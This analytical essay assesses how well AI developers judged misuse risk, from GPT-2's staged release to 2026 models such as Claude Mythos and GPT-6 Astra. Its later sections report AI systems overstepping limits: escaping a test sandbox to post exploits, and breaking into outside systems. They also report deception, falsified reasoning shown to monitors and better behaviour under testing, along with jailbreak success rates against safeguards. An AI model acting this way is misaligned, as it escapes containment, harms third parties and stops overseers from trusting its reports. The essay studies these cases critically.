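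| Detectability | People would have to become more sceptical, and the field needed better countermeasures | OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, too little to use alone | Right about the difficulty, with no estimate of it |
| Kind of misuse | Fake news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing | People used language models for all four, and also flooded the internet with low-grade text for money | Mostly right, but incomplete |

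OpenAI was good at judging GPT-2's abilities, which it could test on its own computers. It was worst at judging who would misuse the model and when, which depended on people it couldn't observe in advance. Both errors probably came from overestimating what unskilled people could do before simple tools like ChatGPT existed.

Some of the successes were also easy. OpenAI already had the samples when it judged GPT-2's ability. People were committing all four kinds of misuse before GPT-2 existed, so it was fairly easy to predict that someone would eventually use a language model for each. A forecast deserves more credit if it could easily have been wrong, and OpenAI's riskiest judgement was that the danger was close enough to justify withholding this particular model.

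A stricter marker might leave the timing row blank, because OpenAI gave no dates, and a more generous one might accept anything that happened within ten years. The marks also depend on hindsight. But they are more useful than a single verdict of right or wrong, because they show the limits of what OpenAI knew.

### What experts need

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable clues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For example, experienced nurses could sense that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock traders should not be expected to have similar intuition about a share's future value, because the price would already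 reflect any reliable clue in public information. Nurses and traders may both feel sure, so their confidence does not tell us which to believe.

OpenAI's staff began to worry about GPT-2 when they read its output and found it alarming. This was an intuitive judgement, though they later did more systematic research.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They forecast rain every day and find out within hours whether it fell. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe records that the US Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, including more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by only three percentage points on average. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reported that forecasters could also give reliable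 probabilities for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

Most other people are overconfident. In experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained a quantity such as the population of a country. The true value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 summary of the research that Daily Speculations reposted in 2023, adds that overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task and that training reduces it only to a limited extent. Many of these participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the figures may not apply to engineers judging their own model. But the engineers would probably not be better calibrated on a question as hard as how people would misuse GPT-2.

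Feedback seems to help. In a 1958 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and said how confident they were. After each of five sessions, they saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. By the last session, the average gap between the two had shrunk by 48%. It grew by 36% among people who did not get this feedback, but there were only six of them.

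Skill at one kind of forecast may not extend to a closely related one. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, studied 14 professional forecasters in St Louis over the winter of 1972–73. The forecasters were reliable about the chance of rain at a given place, which they estimated every working day. Winkler and Murphy also asked them for the chance of rain at one or more of 20 rain gauges in the area. This has to be at least as high as the chance at any single gauge, and the forecasters' estimates were much too low on average. They knew the local weather very well but had not practised this kind of forecast.

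Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and consider it the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at noticing fraud. OpenAI's researchers were experienced at building language models, but that work gave them little practice in predicting what spammers and propagandists would do. Those two tasks differ much more than predicting rain at one gauge differs from predicting rain at any of twenty.

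Forecasting misuse is more like forecasting politics than forecasting rain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein say the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the difficulty of the task, because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins draws a less bleak lesson from Tetlock's book, that experts forecast badly but still did better than other people, though worse than simple algorithms.

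Tetlock and others later ran forecasting tournaments, in which people gave probabilities for specific events whose outcomes would soon be known. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from one tournament, made by 743 people about 199 events over two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that forecasters became more accurate when they were trained in probability, when they worked in teams, and when the organisers grouped the best forecasters together. People can therefore forecast political events with some skill, at least over short periods. But the tournament questions had to have clear answers and deadlines, and OpenAI set no clear test or deadline for the four uses it feared.

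OpenAI lacked most of what this research recommends. Its staff could get quick feedback about the model by typing a prompt and reading the result, but feedback about misuse was slow and ambiguous. OpenAI also had no practice judging such releases, because nobody had released a text generator of this quality before.

It is less clear whether the misuse of language models is regular enough for anyone to become good at predicting it. Opponents who adapt don't rule this out, since Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular enough for skill to develop. People who run spam filters probably have the most relevant experience, because they deal with attacks every day and soon find out which ones get through. OpenAI consulted security experts during the staged release, but we don't know how much their advice changed its estimates.

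In its favour, OpenAI acknowledged in February that the situation was new to it. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case fits no known pattern as a mark of real expertise.

### No feedback from withheld models

A developer that never releases a model doesn't find out what the release would have done. Suppose a developer judges 100 models, publishes the 80 it considers safe and permanently withholds the other 20. If four of the published models cause serious harm, the developer learns that it underestimated the danger of those four. But its records would look the same whether 18 of the withheld models would have caused serious harm or only two.

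Such a developer can learn that it was too careless, but not that it was too careful. If it adjusted its standards only in response to known mistakes, it would withhold more and more. Commercial pressure to publish may well outweigh this tendency, but that pressure is not evidence about danger either.

Precautions can also make the feedback misleading. Kahneman and Klein discuss environments that the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked" because people learn the wrong lesson from experience in them. In one of Hogarth's examples, an early 20th-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A developer's precaution can instead make a correct warning look like a false alarm, because no harm follows if the precaution works.

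GPT-2 is more informative than most withheld models because OpenAI eventually published it, and because the releases of OpenGPT-2 and CTRL had already given some idea of what would happen when it did. Rival models provide such evidence only when another group publishes one of similar ability and someone monitors how people use it. This is least likely for a model far ahead of its rivals, or for one so dangerous that every developer keeps it private.

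A developer can use such evidence only if it records its forecast before the outcome is known. For each model, it could write down the probability of specified harms within a year if it publishes the model and if it doesn't. It could then score the forecast for the choice it made, and roughly check the other forecast against what happened with similar models from other groups.

### Can anything stand in for experience?

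People can sometimes judge a new danger without having lived through it. Jeremy Howard needed only arithmetic and some knowledge of an earlier model to make a good estimate of what a copy of GPT-2 would cost. Developers can also use analogies, experiments and threat models, which describe who might attack, by what steps and with what resources.

Good forecasters use analogies systematically. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* describes training that encouraged people to use reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. A forecaster can base a starting estimate on how often an outcome occurred in such a set, then adjust it for how the new case differs.

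Solaiman and colleagues predicted that an easy public interface would help unskilled people misuse text generators, and later events largely confirmed this. They reasoned by analogy with an app for making deepfakes and with LOIC, a program that lets its users help overwhelm a website with traffic. Both tools had let unskilled people do something that used to require expertise.

Choosing the right comparison is harder before the outcome is known. OpenAI's comparisons with biotechnology and cybersecurity suggested caution, while Hugh Zhang's comparison with Photoshop suggested that people would adapt. GPT-2 resembled all three in some ways, and nobody could tell which resemblance mattered more from how often past outcomes had occurred.

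Experiments such as the Cornell surveys and OpenAI's detection tests avoid much of this difficulty, and they give quick, clear feedback, which people judging misuse usually lack. A developer could learn more from them by asking its staff to predict each result beforehand. After a few dozen experiments, it would know whose predictions to trust, at least about what a model can do. But surveys of readers can't show whether spammers will choose to use the model.

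The three tiers of misusers that Solaiman and colleagues described are a simple example of a threat model that includes motives. Kahneman and Klein suggest that fire commanders learn partly from fires they have only imagined. They recommend a related exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member spends two minutes writing down why. OpenAI could have run a premortem for each of its options, with one group imagining that publishing GPT-2 had caused a scandal and another imagining that nine months of secrecy had achieved nothing.

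Still, fire commanders base their imagined fires on real ones they have fought. Someone without that experience can easily produce a detailed story that is wrong at every step. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised a similar worry about a large American study of nuclear reactor safety from the 1970s, which combined estimated ranges for the failure rates of many components. They argued that if the experts' ranges were too narrow at every level, the errors would compound instead of cancelling out. Errors can also compound in a threat model of GPT-2. If an attack takes four steps and each has a 25% chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.4% chance. An analyst who estimates 50% for each step gets 6.3%, sixteen times too high.

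These methods work best for judging things that depend on the technology, such as how convincing the text is or how much a copy would cost. They help less in predicting what people will want to do with a model and when they will start. OpenAI could only guess at that until it let the public use the smaller versions of GPT-2.

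## Have developers judged danger better since GPT-2?

Developers have become much better at testing what a model can do before they release it. In February 2019 OpenAI had little more than samples and its staff's impressions. By 2026 it had a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability and tests for whether a model had reached it, and outside evaluators were running their own tests on the strongest models. But developers still rarely say how likely they think harm is, so their judgement is almost as hard to score as in 2019.

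The table compares the GPT-2 decision with five later ones. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as taking control of a computer.

| Model | Hazard claimed | Evidence at the time | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Deceptive and abusive text in bulk | Hand-picked samples | OpenAI withheld the full weights for nine months | An equivalent was public after six months; no known serious misuse |
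| GPT-3, June 2020 | Misuse such as misleading political text | Readers could barely tell its news stories from human ones | Customers could use it only through OpenAI's interface | OpenAI caught hundreds of misusers; a free model of similar size took two years |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Tests that could not rule this out | Anthropic filtered answers and guarded the weights more closely | General release; no publicly known weapon made with its help |
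| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biological and computer attacks using altered weights | OpenAI's own attempt to make the model dangerous | None that OpenAI could enforce after release | Public use that OpenAI cannot monitor |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attacks on important software | Working exploits, and tests by a government institute | Only selected organisations could use it | A wider release in June, withdrawal within days, and a new version by September |
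| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Attacks on software, by users or by the model itself | Tests against a written threshold | OpenAI delayed it and limited its hacking abilities | Release in September; OpenAI cancelled the next version |

### Selling access instead of publishing weights

OpenAI had some of the evidence for GPT-3 that it had lacked for GPT-2. In an experiment reported in the May 2020 paper that introduced the model, people trying to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from human ones were right only about 52% of the time. OpenAI then sold access to the model through an API and did not release the weights.

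Other developers also became less willing to publish weights. Irene Solaiman, who was first author on OpenAI's report on the staged release, was working at Hugging Face when she published *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She sorted systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and found that restrictions on language models had become more common since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed open, while large companies usually kept their stronger ones closed. The timing does not prove that GPT-2 caused this. Stronger models may need more safeguards, and by then more large companies could build them and had reason to sell them.

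Few developers copied GPT-2's method of publishing one size after another. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Stability AI did try a form of staging in 2022, when it hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion for users before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that someone leaked the weights after 12 days, which shows that a leak can cut short a developer's planned pause for study.

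GPT-3's lead lasted longer than GPT-2's. More than 1,000 researchers collaborated on BLOOM, a fully open model of about the same size as GPT-3, and published it in July 2022, two years after OpenAI began selling access. That fits the earlier calculation that others take longer to match an expensive model than a cheap one.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under a policy it had written in advance. The policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It said it had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

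This resembles OpenAI's position in 2019, when it was not sure GPT-2 was safe. But Anthropic's precaution had a much smaller downside, because the filters blocked a narrow set of dangerous requests and left most users alone. By the earlier calculation, a delay that removes a tenth of the risk and produces no new knowledge is worthwhile only if the chance of serious misuse exceeds 10%. For a precaution that removes as much risk with a tenth of the downside, the threshold is 1%. A developer can therefore justify targeted safeguards at a much lower risk, and with a less certain forecast, than it would need to justify withholding a whole model.

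OpenAI used a test to justify publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's filters, so OpenAI could not rely on them. Its researchers instead tried "malicious fine-tuning", training the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already sold and rated below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than open models that others had published.

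I think this was an improvement on 2019. OpenAI tried the attack it feared before publishing, whereas with GPT-2 it had published two versions before its partners at Middlebury reported on fine-tuning for propaganda. The comparison with existing open models also gives some evidence of how much difference withholding the model would make, which OpenAI had hardly any evidence about in February 2019. But OpenAI could test only the methods its own researchers knew, and outsiders can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

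### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not offer the model to the public for the time being. Its reason was that Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them. The Decoder describes several of the flaws:

- a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine simply by connecting to it
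- a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without noticing anything wrong
- a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD, for which Mythos also built a working exploit without help

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about Mythos's ability to turn software flaws into small footholds and combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic compared Mythos with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181.

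These results are far better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The test shows quickly and clearly whether an exploit works, which is feedback that people judging misuse usually lack. It also measures something close to the harmful act itself, whereas a convincing news story is several steps away from a successful propaganda campaign. The two models also differed enormously, while the Cornell survey found no clear difference between the two largest versions of GPT-2.

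Outsiders could not check most of the claims, however. Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no fix, and that describing them would be irresponsible. It did have people review some of the model's reports. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. If the unreviewed reports were about as accurate, this supports Anthropic's estimate of thousands of serious flaws.

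Anthropic also made some of its secret claims checkable later. For at least one unfixed flaw, it published a hash, a short string that a standard procedure calculates from a document. Readers can't recover the document from the hash, but once the document is public, they can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April.

### Project Glasswing and the use of the delay

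Anthropic gave Mythos to companies and software foundations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations got access to scan important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it had not put on sale.

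This arrangement corrected two of the faults in the GPT-2 release. Partners had access from the day of the announcement, whereas OpenAI didn't begin forming partnerships for GPT-2 until May. They also had a clear task, which was to fix flaws. Once users install a fix, an attacker can't use that flaw however good the attacker's model is, so the delay could permanently remove some of the risk. The GPT-2 delay mostly postponed the risk, because there was nothing equivalent to fix and the detectors were weak.

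How much risk restricting access to Mythos removed depends on how fast people repaired their software. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that Mythos finds flaws but does not solve the problem of patching them, and that maintainers often could not keep up with the reports they already had. It accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but argues that money and attention should go to repairs instead of ever tighter limits on access.

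The time available was also short. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by the Stimson Center, estimates that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Counting from April, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The general public waited about six months for a copy of GPT-2, so Mythos would have had a similar or slightly longer lead, despite being a much more complex system.

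### Outside tests of the claims

The British government's AI Security Institute had been testing AI systems for hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Claude Mythos Preview with a series of earlier models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, stressed that the institute could not determine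 whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The improvement on the first attack could be luck, because with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. Solving the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

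Another outside assessment was more cautious about how much Mythos added. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that researchers had already used older models to produce sophisticated exploits in hours, and that weaker models built into specialised systems have sometimes outperformed stronger ones. If so, some attackers could have achieved nearly as much without Mythos. Zachary Lipton raised the same question about GPT-2, of what people could already do without the model, and tests of Mythos alone cannot answer it.

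People who maintain widely used software had evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's word. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, told reporters that AI-written security reports had been so obviously wrong that they were funny, but had become good about a month before he spoke. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both comments concern AI in general, so they don't confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos.

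### The wider release

Anthropic kept Mythos restricted for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Stimson Center describes as the same underlying model with several layers of safeguards. If a request touched on hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the system passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Users received a notice of the switch unless the request concerned copying. Researchers objected to the hidden switch, and Anthropic apologised and made it visible two days later.

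On 12 June Amazon warned the White House that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. The government responded by barring all foreign nationals from both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply user by user, so it withdrew both models for everyone. By 1 September it had launched Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations only, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

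Anthropic hosted the model, so it could reverse the release, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. The episode also shows that Anthropic's judgement of its safeguards was harder to trust than its judgement of the model. Anthropic had months of test results on what Mythos could do, but it had to release Fable to learn some of what determined people would do to it.

The benefits of the restricted period are easier to document than the harm. Anthropic and its partners found serious flaws in software that millions of people rely on. Defenders benefit only once they fix a flaw, so the number they fixed before June would be the best measure. Gary Marcus, who thought the danger overblown, and the Stimson Center, which took it seriously, both reviewed events in June, and neither described a damaging attack by someone using Mythos. We would expect this whether the model was dangerous but limited to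 careful users or was less dangerous to begin with.

The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Mythos broke out of a secured test environment at Anthropic, got access to the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. Nobody had misused the model. OpenAI's four fears in 2019 all concerned what people would do with a model after release, and withholding a model doesn't prevent incidents during testing.

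### "Scare, hype, release"

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, saw the June release as proof of a trick. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he observed that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning. He added that two months after the warning, just as customers were cutting their AI budgets, the model was apparently no longer too dangerous to sell. He also pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before helping to found Anthropic, and accused them of "running literally the same play for seven years".

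He is right about the people and about the incentive, since a frightening announcement also advertises a powerful product. But a cynical company and a sincere one that needed time to prepare would both issue a warning and then release the model, so we can't tell from that sequence alone which kind Anthropic is.

The changes made between the warning and the release are more informative. Very little changed with GPT-2, since OpenAI eventually published the same model it had withheld. Anthropic released Mythos with its riskiest functions blocked, and in September it was still reserving the less restricted version for chosen organisations. Marcus dismissed the safeguards as "some guardrails" that Anthropic had tacked on. If they were as weak as that suggests, either the underlying model was not very dangerous or Anthropic had released it too early. The White House acted as if it believed the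 release was too early.

The developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he wrote, in a passage The Decoder quotes, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted". I think the test results justify treating the two cases differently. Sceptics in 2019 had only OpenAI's samples to judge, and could reasonably find them unimpressive, as Hugh Zhang did. By 2026 they had to account for 181 working exploits, a government institute's results and the experience of people who maintain Linux.

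This evidence rebuts the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic estimated the danger correctly. An exploit that works in a test can still fail against a company with a competent security team, and nobody has published a measurement of how often that would happen.

### Did GPT-2 make later warnings less believable?

GPT-2 gave critics an argument against later warnings. Marcus used it against Anthropic seven years later, and The Decoder began its account of Mythos by recalling how the industry "rolled its eyes" at OpenAI. Both also repeated the headline phrase "too dangerous to release" as if it were OpenAI's own.

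Governments and companies still took the Mythos warning seriously. Some of the world's largest technology companies joined Glasswing. On 2 June the Trump administration, which had favoured light regulation of AI, issued an executive order that set up federal screening of some new models for up to 30 days before release. The Stimson Center treats the order as a direct result of Mythos and describes the debate since April as having "an edge of panic". Marcus himself complained that too many people had believed Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that people had learned from GPT-2 to disbelieve such warnings.

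The government's actions are imperfect evidence of what officials believed. Anthropic had recently clashed with the government over the military use of Claude, and the Stimson Center raises the possibility that officials used safety measures partly to discipline the company. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Mythos. The partners' decision to join is clearer evidence, though free use of a powerful model would have attracted even companies with only mild concerns.

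In principle, one false alarm should not change a listener's mind much. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be careful, in which case 30% of its warnings come true, or prone to hype, in which case only 5% do. You should then give its first warning a 17.5% chance of coming true. If no harm follows, the probability that the company is careful falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

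and you should give its next warning a chance of about 15.6%. A fall of two percentage points would rarely justify ignoring it. Someone who stops listening altogether after one such case is overreacting, unless they had other reasons for distrust. Of course, people may well overreact, and a story like GPT-2's is easier to remember than a probability.

Kroah-Hartman's experience suggests that direct evidence can overcome a history of false alarms. The kernel's developers had received many worthless AI-generated reports, and he had learned to laugh at them, but he noticed within weeks when the reports became accurate. He could check each report, whereas most people can't check a claim about an unreleased model, so the company's reputation matters more to them.

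Nobody seems to have measured how GPT-2 affected the public's belief in later warnings. Researchers could easily test this by reminding a random half of several hundred people about GPT-2, showing all of them a warning about a new model, and comparing how far each group believed it. Until someone does, it is reasonable to conclude that GPT-2 made later warnings easier to mock but did not stop powerful organisations from acting on one that came with strong evidence.

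### OpenAI's threshold and the models of autumn 2026

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. It told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) carried the news). By 1 September it had decided that the model did have such abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the written definition it used. A model is "Critical" if it can do either of the following:

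- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI had no such definition for GPT-2, but with Astra an outsider can compare the definition with the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI suspected the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also watched it take over a computer through a well-protected browser.

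Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, not to withhold the model. Two days later it released Astra, with access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. The decision to release therefore depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the standard for that was much vaguer than the threshold. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but did not say how low that risk had to be.

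The published figures do not settle the question. In tests with prompts designed to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts on Astra were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and runs separate filters, or higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the risk, which would have to account for all of this and the number of people trying.

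OpenAI was also worried about what Astra might do on its own. Before its release, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It then gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra attempted none.

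If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical account of the model, that observing no failures does not establish reliability. The same caution applies to the 2019 statement that there was "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2.

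Later that month OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported a change of plan, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions honestly, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

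This case fits Marcus's pattern badly. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, and telling customers that a product is deceptive is poor advertising. OpenAI also had a definite result to act on, which it never had with GPT-2. But doing worse than the previous model is a relative standard, which does not show that the previous model was safe enough. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version.

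### Models that may never come out

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether this could be fixed. Some wanted to keep the models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

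In Mills's report, as in what OpenAI's staff told Shevlane about GPT-2, the people with the most experience of a model were alarmed by it. The 2026 employees had more evidence, including test results and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders had seen what an unreleased model could do when an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Mills's sources were anonymous, and the companies have not published the tests those sources described. The headline, like those of 2019, went further than the article. It called the models "too powerful to ever release", while the article described a debate among employees.

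Withholding a model would also achieve less now than it seemed to in 2019, when OpenAI could treat GPT-2 as harmless while it stayed on the company's computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company uses its own models and has to make them safe from training onwards. If the strongest models stay inside a few companies, those companies also gain an advantage that nobody outside can examine. Solaiman and the Stimson Center both warn about this concentration of power.

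### Better tests, few forecasts

A developer in 2026 can answer several questions OpenAI had to guess at in February 2019. It can measure whether a model does a harmful task, compare the result with a definition it wrote beforehand, and ask an outside body to test the model. OpenAI's account of Astra, for example, includes alignment evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

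Nearly all of this concerns the model rather than the people who might misuse it, which is where OpenAI's judgement of GPT-2 was weakest. This matters less for hacking than it did for synthetic text, because criminals and governments already spend heavily on breaking into computers, so we don't have to guess whether they would want a better tool. But how many would get past the safeguards, how soon, and how much damage they would do are still matters of opinion, and *Path to Astra* gives no probability for any of them.

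There are a few signs of change. The Astra system card has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on OpenAI staff's coding work. OpenAI could properly test such a forecast by comparing it with what the model later does for real users. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also tested whether its ordinary safeguards would have stopped it, and believes they would have. That is useful, but it is easier to design a test that catches a known incident than to predict the next one.

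Developers have some good reasons not to publish forecasts of misuse. A company that announces a 10% chance of a major attack may frighten customers, attract lawsuits or point attackers to a weakness. Anthropic's hashes suggest a way round this. A developer could add random text to its private forecast, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish only the hash. A year later it could reveal the document, and anyone could check that the numbers had not changed.
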